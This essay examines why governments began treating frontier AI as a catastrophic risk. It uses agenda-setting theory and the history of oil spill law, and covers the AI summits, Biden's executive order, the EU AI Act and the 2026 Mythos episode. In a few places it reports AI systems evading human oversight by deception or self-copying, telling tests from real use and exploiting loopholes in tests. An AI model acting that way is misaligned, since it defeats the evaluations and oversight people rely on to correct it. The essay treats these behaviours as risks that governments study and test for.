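# Why governments began to treat advanced AI as a serious risk, and how the change compares with nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet

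## How a technology becomes a problem for government

Governments have had policies on artificial intelligence (AI) for about a decade, and for most of that time they treated it as a source of economic growth. In 2023 heads of government, ministers and regulators began to say that its most advanced forms could cause a catastrophe. Governments held international summits, commissioned expert reports and set up state institutes to test AI models. Official attention fell in 2025 and rose again in 2026. Observers disagree about the cause. Some think officials were responding to what the systems could do. Others think they were following advocates and AI companies, or voters. Sceptics see either the kind of panic that new technologies often cause, or a shallow concern that governments set aside whenever they face economic competition. Governments have faced this kind of choice before, with nuclear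 technology, genetic engineering and the internet, and they chose differently each time.

Three terms recur in the debate. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in early 2023, was frontier AI then but no longer is. "Catastrophic risk" is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential services, for example if terrorists used an AI model to design a new pathogen and released it. Human extinction is the extreme case. "Loss of control" is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, for example because it has copied itself onto computers around the world. No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, and governments ignore many problems that already hurt people, so their interest in this risk needs explaining.

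### Problems, proposals and politics

The most widely used account of how problems reach governments comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government in a 1984 book. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, Kingdon described three "streams" of activity that run separately and can come in any order. He rejected the idea of a fixed sequence in which a policymaker spots a problem, officials work up the options and the policymaker picks the best one. In the problem stream, people in government come to see a condition as something they ought to fix. In the policy stream, researchers, civil servants, legislators' staff and interest groups work on proposals, often for years before anybody in power takes an interest. A proposal survives if it looks workable and affordable, and if it is acceptable to specialists and elected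 officials. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, pressure from organised groups and shifts in the national mood.

Occasionally all three come together for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. Most windows close before anyone has used them. The people best placed to use them are what he called policy entrepreneurs, such as politicians or leaders of interest groups who keep a favourite proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Policymakers may stay interested in a problem only when they know that a solution already exists, so when a government takes notice can depend more on the state of the proposals than on the size of the danger.

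DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis point out that Kingdon's scheme suits issues that people can see in more than one way. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which officials have treated as a source of jobs and taxes, as a harmful product that people are free to use, and as an epidemic. Each view leads to a different policy, and AI can be seen in at least as many ways.

Critics usually complain that the scheme is too elastic, because with hindsight one can find three streams behind almost any law. Cairney and Zahariadis concede that it began as a metaphor and have tried to attach measurable indicators to it. The scheme also stopped too early in the process of making law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that treats getting a problem onto the agenda and getting a law passed as separate steps, each with its own window. In Øvald's 2024 revision,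 the first step produces only a "policy commitment", which a different set of people must then bargain into law.

### The oil spill bill

American law on oil spills took a long time to clear both hurdles. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled 29 million gallons of crude oil that fouled the coasts of Britain and France, and in 1969 an offshore well blew out near Santa Barbara, California. Congress responded in 1970 with a law that made spillers liable for clean-up costs up to a limit. In 1975 the federal government proposed a more ambitious plan for a single national system of liability and compensation, and the House committee that took it up added a fund paid for by the industry. Walter Jones, a congressman who sponsored the bill from the start, described its history with some bitterness in *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones 1989). He said his committee had approved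 a version in every Congress for fourteen years and the full House had passed it in five of them, yet it had never become law. The main obstacle was a dispute over whether the federal scheme should override the states' own liability laws and clean-up funds. The Reagan administration also opposed the bill outright from 1981 until it changed its mind in 1984.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal were in place, but the politics was not. Jones introduced the bill yet again on 16 March 1989. Eight days later the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled almost 11 million gallons of oil. Support in Congress then grew. According to the timeline in *30 Years Ago*, by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, the House passed the bill by 375 votes to 5 in November. Both chambers later approved the final text with no votes against, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on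 18 August 1990.

Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event, meaning a sudden, widely seen event that moves a problem up the agenda. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why only some change policy. The Exxon Valdez spill did visible damage and broke the fourteen-year deadlock. Birkland found that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to less concrete results. Its effects were not visible, and opinion on nuclear power was already polarised. According to Signé's summary of Birkland's findings, whether a focusing event opens a policy window depends largely on whether the public already cares about the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the moment.

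The oil bill's history supports him. The Amoco Cadiz lost 68 million gallons off Brittany in 1978, and the Ixtoc I well leaked at least 125 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico in 1979 and 1980. Both spills were far larger than that of the Exxon Valdez, but neither got the bill passed. Even the Exxon Valdez spill was not quite enough. Crow (1990), in *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers*, reported in June 1990 that little had happened since negotiators from the two chambers began trying to reconcile their texts, and that new tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might prompt them to act. There had already been many accidents, including three tanker spills within 24 hours in June 1989 (NOAA, 2015).

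However, *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, a study of congressional votes after five disasters, including Three Mile Island and the Exxon Valdez, found that representatives were on average less likely to vote for the bills connected with them. Disasters may therefore lead to regulation by forcing votes on bills that congressional leaders had been content to leave alone, rather than by changing individual legislators' minds.

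### Why attention fades

What happened to oil spills between 1970 and 1989 looks much like the "issue-attention cycle" that Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, had described. Anthony Downs, an American economist, thought that public alarm about most domestic problems rises and falls with little regard to whether the problem itself is getting worse. He distinguished five stages:

1. The pre-problem stage, when the condition is bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
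2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, when dramatic events wake the public up and people expect a quick solution.
3. Realising the cost, when it becomes plain that a solution would take a great deal of money and that some people profit from the way things are.
4. Gradual decline, as people grow discouraged, frightened or bored and some newer issue takes over.
5. The post-problem stage, a "twilight realm" of occasional revivals, in which the agencies and programmes from the years of alarm usually live on.

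Oil tanker wrecks in the late 1960s caused alarm, and a law quickly followed. A dispute then arose over who would pay for spills and whose law would apply. In 1980 the toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, drew Congress's attention away from oil spills to hazardous waste, and the law it passed on that subject took over the oil bill's nickname, "Superfund". From then until the Exxon Valdez spill, there was a small federal clean-up fund for oil spills, a committee kept pursuing the issue, and interest rose briefly after each wreck.

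Downs relied on his own impressions of American opinion. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Activity in almost every policy field had a clear peak decade. But in the five fields where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards. Decades are a coarse unit, and five fields is a small sample. Still, attention to nearly any issue should be expected to fall after a peak, so a fall alone is poor evidence that officials have changed their minds about the danger.

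Catastrophic AI risk only partly fits the cycle. Downs expected the cycle to affect problems that hurt only a minority, stem from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and hold no lasting excitement. The second condition holds, because many people profit from advanced AI. But a catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone, though nobody has suffered one yet, and the idea of machines escaping human control is unusually exciting for a policy issue.

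### Too early to know, too late to change

Governments that wait for a disaster before regulating a technology find it harder to control. The best-known statement of this problem is by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, whose 1980 formulation Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, governments could still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the slowness to the constituencies that have by then grown up around the technology and want it to continue. When smog became a public complaint, for example, millions of Americans already depended on driving, and a powerful highway lobby supported them.

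Collingridge thought some control was still possible. He advised governments to prefer decisions they could later reverse, keep several technical options open, and choose systems in which mistakes would do little harm. Genus and Stirling complain, with reason, that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

Birkland's work makes the dilemma more uncomfortable, because legislatures respond to visible damage, which comes late. With oil spills the delay was tolerable, since shipowners could replace single-hulled tankers with double-hulled ones afterward. If people lost control of an AI system, they might have no chance to repair the damage. But a government that acts early does so with limited knowledge, and may burden a useful technology to prevent a harm that would never have happened.

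### Five measures of official attention

Five signs show how seriously a government takes the risk: public statements, money and staff, expert bodies, government access to models before release, and binding duties. Public statements include speeches, communiqués and signed declarations. Expert bodies are scientific panels and the state institutes that test frontier AI, which most countries first called AI safety institutes. Access before release lets government testers examine a model while the company can still change it. A binding duty is a legal obligation with a penalty for breach, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a company makes publicly to a government but no law enforces.

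Statements are the weakest sign that a government takes a risk seriously. A leader can warn of catastrophe in one speech and promise growth in the next, and a successor can drop the subject without repealing anything. A government that wants to impose a binding duty has to win a vote or a rule-making fight against firms that stand to lose by it, and the duty stays in force after public concern fades. Two administrations endorsed an oil spill compensation law before 1989, but people whose beaches were polluted could not claim compensation under it because it had not been enacted.

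The signs in between need more careful interpretation. Peters and Hogwood thought budgets were a poor guide to political attention because spending rises and falls without anyone deciding that it should, whereas somebody has to decide to create a new organisation. They also warned that governments can reorganise departments without changing the work they do. Government access to AI models before release shows more commitment than a budget or a new organisation, though much depends on whether companies grant it voluntarily or the law requires it. Even a legal duty can be weak. The oil spill law of 1970 capped liability at such low levels that by 1989 the government had committed nearly $150 million to clean-ups and recovered $82.5 million, including fines.

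### Official AI policy before ChatGPT

By any of these measures, AI catastrophe barely appeared in the joint documents of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the subject through them. The French president François Mitterrand mentioned artificial intelligence in a 1982 address, but the term then almost disappeared until 2016, when it returned in a declaration about research and development. In 2017 G7 ministers wrote of "immense benefits to our economies and societies" and included an annex on "human centric" AI. In 2019 the leaders noted possible effects on the economy, privacy, data protection and democracy. AI was not a central subject of their summits in 2021 and 2022.

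The G7 leaders came closest to the later concern in 2018, at Charlevoix in Canada, when they undertook to encourage industry to deal with issues that included "safety" and "potential misuse" alongside liability and gender bias. None of the passages that Kraus quotes from these years mentions mass death or a system that people cannot stop. Seven governments have to agree on a communiqué, so individual officials may well have had worries that they could not get into one. But the public position was that AI was good for growth and needed watching for bias, loss of privacy and abuse.

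The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued its principles on AI in 2019. The following year, fifteen founding members set up the Global Partnership on AI, pledging to respect those principles and support "responsible and human-centric" development. Companies faced no penalties under either. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, by contrast, would put binding duties on companies across the European Union. Around mid-2022, France proposed extending the draft to general-purpose models. Kraus does not indicate that fear of catastrophe motivated this proposal. When ChatGPT appeared that November, the European Union therefore already had a draft law and a proposal to extend it to the kind of model that was about to alarm people.

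## From ChatGPT to the Bletchley and Seoul summits, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up within five days. ChatGPT drew attention to AI without doing any visible damage, unlike the tanker wrecks and earthquakes that Birkland studied. Governments hardly reacted for nearly four months. Then, between late March and the end of May 2023, well-known scientists and company heads warned publicly that people might lose control of such systems, and politicians began to repeat the warning.

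### Ten weeks in the spring of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The signatories included the businessman Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. A week after the letter, the British government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, with no new law for the time being. When a reporter asked President Joe Biden on 4 April whether AI was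 dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the prize with Bengio, announced on 1 May that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Three days later the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, another American AI company, met Vice-President Kamala Harris at the White House. Biden briefly joined the meeting and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

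On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, attributed his urgency to an earlier mistake, saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." But extinction was still a strange idea to him. He read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

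The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists the risks they discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This was the first time Downing Street had acknowledged an "existential" risk from AI, though it did not say how likely it thought the worst of these risks was.

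On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October. He said that in the most extreme case humanity might lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet.

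More than one explanation fits this order of events. The warnings came just after the technology had improved markedly, and some came from the people best placed to understand it. But politicians were repeating what others had said. When Downing Street first spoke of existential threats, it had heard from three company heads and did not yet have its own institute to test their models.

### A taskforce, some promises and a code

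In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that other developers build on. At first ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt such models as well as make them safe, but by the meeting of 24 May they were stressing its work on safety. In June they appointed as its chairman Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently published an essay urging a slower race towards "God-like AI". He recruited researchers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. The taskforce's initial funding was large for a new government unit but small by the industry's standards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

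The American government began with voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to let people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave before release, a practice known as red-teaming. They also agreed to protect their unreleased models from theft and share information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such regulations followed in the United States during this period.

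The G7 took a similar approach with more countries. Its leaders started talks on advanced AI at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and on 30 October they published a code of conduct with eleven recommended actions for developers. The first is to identify and reduce risks before and after release, including the risks that a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, enable offensive hacking, or copy itself. These risks went well beyond the bias, privacy and misuse covered in earlier G7 texts. But the code was voluntary, and the G7 set no penalty for ignoring it.

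### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot create new legal powers, so Biden had to rely on existing powers over private companies. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to supply it can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year.

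The text, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models". Biden defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples:

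- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last of these is loss of control, now in an instrument with legal force.

Because nobody could measure these dangers directly, the order used computing power as a stand-in until the department chose something better. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that, so the rule was meant for the next generation of models. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any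 computing cluster that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which at full speed would reach the training threshold in about twelve days.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government what they were training, who held the finished model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they protected them against theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons and whether it was capable of "self-replication or propagation". They did not need permission to train or release a model. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud-computing firms to report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden used emergency economic powers for these rules, as he told Congress in a message printed as *House Document 118-75*.

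The order dealt with catastrophic risk mainly in the first of its eight principles. The principles also covered workers, consumers, civil rights, privacy and competition, among other things. A president can cancel a predecessor's order without asking Congress, and Donald Trump cancelled this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

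### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak had announced in June that Britain would hold the first international summit on AI safety. It took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. In a press release, the UK Government (2023) called the declaration a "world-first agreement". New Zealand added its name a year later.

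In the key sentence of the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023, para. 4), the governments wrote that the most significant capabilities of frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They traced the danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do. The declaration uses "catastrophic" once and never uses "existential" or "extinction". Much of the rest concerns economic opportunity, development, bias, privacy and the need for a "pro-innovation" approach.

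The declaration imposes no obligations. In it, governments resolve to cooperate "as appropriate" through existing forums and "encourage" companies to be transparent about how they measure dangerous capabilities. No government promised to pass a law, test a model or refrain from building one, and the only date in the agenda was for another meeting in 2024. This vagueness is probably why the United States and China could both agree to it. The declaration was still a real change from the G7's joint texts before ChatGPT.

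On the second day, a smaller group met without China. Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies or company divisions discussed testing new models, before and after release, for risks to national security and public safety. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK Government's record of the session, sets out plans and shared ambitions, but in it no company committed to handing over any particular model. Sunak turned his taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, whose first job was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

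The same week, Vice-President Harris announced that the United States, the largest AI power, would set up an institute to test frontier models. In a speech in London, she disputed which dangers deserved the most attention. She objected to a narrow reading of "existential", and asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

### Binding rules in Europe

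In November 2023, as the European Union negotiated its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that the makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves under codes of conduct. France had earlier proposed bringing such models into the law. The European Parliament wanted legal duties and largely got them in the compromise reached that December. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, the member states adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

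Under the Act, all makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Makers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The law presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. These companies must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce Union-wide risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties did not apply until August 2025, and the power to fine began a year later.

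The drafters copied the Bletchley declaration's phrase about misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" into the preamble of the Act. The declaration was not binding, but the Act carries large fines. China also had binding rules for companies on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023 and dealt mostly with the content that systems may produce for the public.

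### Seoul: company commitments and a network of institutes

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, this time from well beyond America. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Mistral AI of France and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates alongside the large American firms.

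The full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, sets out the steps each company agreed to take. Each would assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release. It would set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep risk below them. If it could not keep risk below them, it undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It was to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

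On paper this goes further than the White House promises of 2023, because a company says in advance what would make it stop. But the company sets the threshold itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and also judges whether it has crossed it. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why in public. They did not all see the purpose in the same way. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI firm, praised the growing focus on disinformation, data security and bias, and wanted effort to go to the problems most likely to occur. Bengio welcomed the pledge to halt models that present extreme risks but said that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Bengio, Clare and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

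In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a leaders' declaration that treated innovation, inclusivity and safety as equal goals. Ministers from twenty-seven countries and the European Union, but not China, joined a separate statement that was more precise about danger than anything said at Bletchley. They recognised that severe risks could come from models that meaningfully help non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The statement is reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers planned to develop proposals on thresholds for such risks in time for the French summit.

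The leaders also declared a "shared ambition" to link their new institutes in a network. Japan had set up an institute in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada had theirs by the end of the year. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the network in San Francisco. The British and American institutes could examine a model before release only with its developer's permission, and the American institute signed agreements for such access with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before their public release, which no government could have done two years earlier. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025.

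### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which ministers described to the UK Parliament as a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

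Bengio chairs the project and has the final say. The British institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, the Montreal AI research centre where he works. More than 30 people write the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then a fuller draft goes to a panel of government nominees, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decide which comments to accept, whereas in the UN's climate panel governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The government nominees on Bengio's project give only technical advice, and the writers make no policy recommendations. This protects the writers' independence but also means no government has to accept their conclusions.

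Thirty countries, including the United States, nominated panel members for the interim version. The United States sent an official from the Commerce Department. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the number as 29, and the published list of countries is the same except that the United States is missing.

The experts' conclusions changed most on cyberattacks. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By 2026 the experts reported that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using it in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent had identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. They still could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

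In 2024 the experts saw no strong evidence that AI systems at the time posed a biological weapons risk. The few studies available did not clearly show that AI helped people obtain pathogens more easily than an internet search would. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that several companies had added safeguards to models released in 2025, because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those results did not establish that the models would help, and the experts remained unsure how far the difficulty of getting materials still holds people back.

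In both versions they concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. In 2026 they added that systems were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without help, and that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. If models behave differently when they detect a test, clean results are weaker evidence that current systems are harmless.

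The second edition's tone is darker partly because it concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the earlier versions had covered. It also used only evidence published before December 2025. But on cyberattacks and biology, the reports addressed the same questions and the findings changed. That change came after the surge of official concern in 2023, so it cannot have caused that concern. Governments signed at Bletchley six months before their own experts reported that the evidence for the gravest risks was thin.

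### How the period scores

The scores below describe the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. A score of 0 means no government had acted. A 1 means only one or two had, or that everything depended on the companies' consent. A 2 means several governments had acted, and a 3 means most of the leading AI countries had. All five measures would have scored 0 in November 2022, when Europe's law was still a draft.

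| Measure | Position at the end of 2024 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | 29 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union on record about possible "catastrophic" harm | 3 |
| Money and staff | £100 million in Britain, C$50 million in Canada, up to $10 million for the American institute | 2 |
| Expert bodies | A network covering nine countries and the European Union; a scientific report with a panel from 30 countries, China among them | 3 |
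| Access before release | British and American tests of some new models, by agreement with the companies | 1 |
| Binding duties | European law in force, but its duties for general-purpose models not yet applicable; an American duty to report, three weeks from repeal | 1 |

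## The view that officials responded to what the systems could do

The simplest explanation of official concern is that AI systems became more powerful and officials noticed. Matthew Barnett made this case in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) on the first day of the Bletchley summit. He was writing for effective altruists, whose movement steers money and careers towards the problems it considers most important. He thought many people worried about AI had misjudged governments by assuming "an inattentive humanity" that would ignore the danger until it was too late.

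That assumption fit an older picture of how AI would arrive. In 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned about AI, described a small team working in a basement until it built a machine clever enough to reprogram itself, which would then surpass humanity within weeks or hours. A government could hardly respond to that, because until the last moment it would see only academics and hobbyists. Barnett pointed out that language models were instead improving over years, in full view of the public.

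He therefore expected governments to tighten the rules as AI systems grew stronger and more people feared losing control of them. He argued that people often think ahead and take expert advice, and that gradual progress would give researchers time to demonstrate the dangers of particular models. He gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He was less confident that governments would regulate well, and gave the example of a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to get round digital locks even for people who were not infringing copyright. Some critics blame the law for discouraging research on cryptography.

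Biden's executive order, the summit and the scientists' warnings all came when AI was still fairly harmless but language models had recently improved. Barnett thought this timing suggested that the models, rather than campaigners, had prompted the response. One reader, Ulrik Horn, countered that effective altruists' funding and research might have influenced politicians. Another, Harrison Durland, asked how often such political talk had led to action, and feared that governments would weaken the rules and move on to the next crisis.

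### What the view predicts

The events of 2023 are a poor test of Barnett's explanation, because the models improved in the same few months that scientists and company heads gave their warnings. A commenter called SammyDMartin, arguing in support of Barnett, noted with approval that the new British institute planned to test models for deceiving their operators, although nobody had yet caught a model pretending to share its makers' aims. But a government that funds tests for behaviour nobody has seen is acting on an argument rather than a demonstration.

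Officials who had dismissed the risk provide a better test of this view. They had already heard the campaigners' arguments and rejected them, so if they changed their minds soon after seeing a new capability, the capability is the most likely reason. If the view is right, they should also be concerned about the specific danger they were shown, and should treat all systems with that capability alike, whoever built them.

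Few governments had dismissed the risk as thoroughly as Donald Trump's. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes four of its officials. Vice-President JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". When the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the American institute in June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation that would largely give American AI companies free rein.

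### Mythos reaches Washington

Eighteen days later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model which it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave the model to twelve American technology and financial firms, and then to about forty more, so that they could repair their software before criminals or foreign states had anything similar.

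Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. The executives all ran banks that regulators consider important to the stability of the financial system, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system rather than the administration's quarrels with Anthropic.

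Bloomberg puts the meeting on Tuesday 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* puts it three days later, probably because Bloomberg broke the news on 10 April. If Bloomberg is right, Bessent and Powell can hardly have been reacting to press coverage. Anthropic says it had discussed the model's cyber capabilities with American officials before the release, so they had probably heard about it from the company.

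Other officials soon took up the subject. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks the same day. Vance held a call with AI companies that month, and on 17 April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the administration. In the following weeks Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to their models. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to about 120.

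Officials acted on Anthropic's warning about Mythos even though they were in a dispute with the company and had strong reasons to dismiss what it said. In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Anthropic then refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models and declared it a "supply-chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American business. Anthropic was challenging the label in court when it announced Mythos.

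Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, concludes that Mythos changed the administration's mind. GZERO Media points out that opinion polls and anger about data centres were also pushing Trump towards regulation. But those pressures had been building for some time, and the White House still published its hands-off framework in March, so they do not explain the sudden change in April.

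It is less clear how many individuals changed their minds, because some of the apparent change came from a change of personnel. Sacks had left his post earlier in the year, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how influence passed to others, especially Bessent, Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Wiles had rarely dealt with AI policy, but Bessent's worries about the banks persuaded her to reopen communication with Anthropic. Lutnick is the best example of an official who did change his mind, because he restricted a frontier model a year after dismissing safety standards. Trump also changed his mind, but only partly.

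### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

Trump hesitated before he put the new concern into writing. In May the White House dropped a planned executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days to examine advanced models before release. Trump said he was worried that it would make American companies lose their lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version. Its main provision lets companies offer their most powerful models to the government for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Trump added that nothing in this scheme authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

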